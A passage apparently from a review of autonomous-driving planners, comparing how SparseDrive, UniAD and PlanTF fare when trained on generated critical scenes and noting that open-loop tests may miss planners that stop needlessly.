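SparseDrive's performance fell much more in CriticalScenes. Its error three seconds ahead rose from 0.95 m to 1.62 m, and its predicted collision rate at that point rose from 0.23% to 0.34%. Generated frames made up almost half of the CriticalScenes training data, several times their share in Seyam and colleagues' mixture. But UniAD trained on the same CriticalScenes data and kept its accuracy, so the new candidate paths may be partly responsible for SparseDrive's larger error.

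Such open-loop tests would miss some kinds of overcaution. A planner that has learned to stop whenever a car comes near could score well on NeuroNCAP, where the inserted car is always a threat and progress doesn't count. A direct check would be to run the same scenes with the inserted car passing harmlessly and count unnecessary stops. ADV-0 did measure progress in closed loop. PlanTF completed 67.4% of its routes after retraining, up from 62.8%, probably because fewer runs ended in a crash. However, the paper reports that the planners gave up some efficiency for safety.
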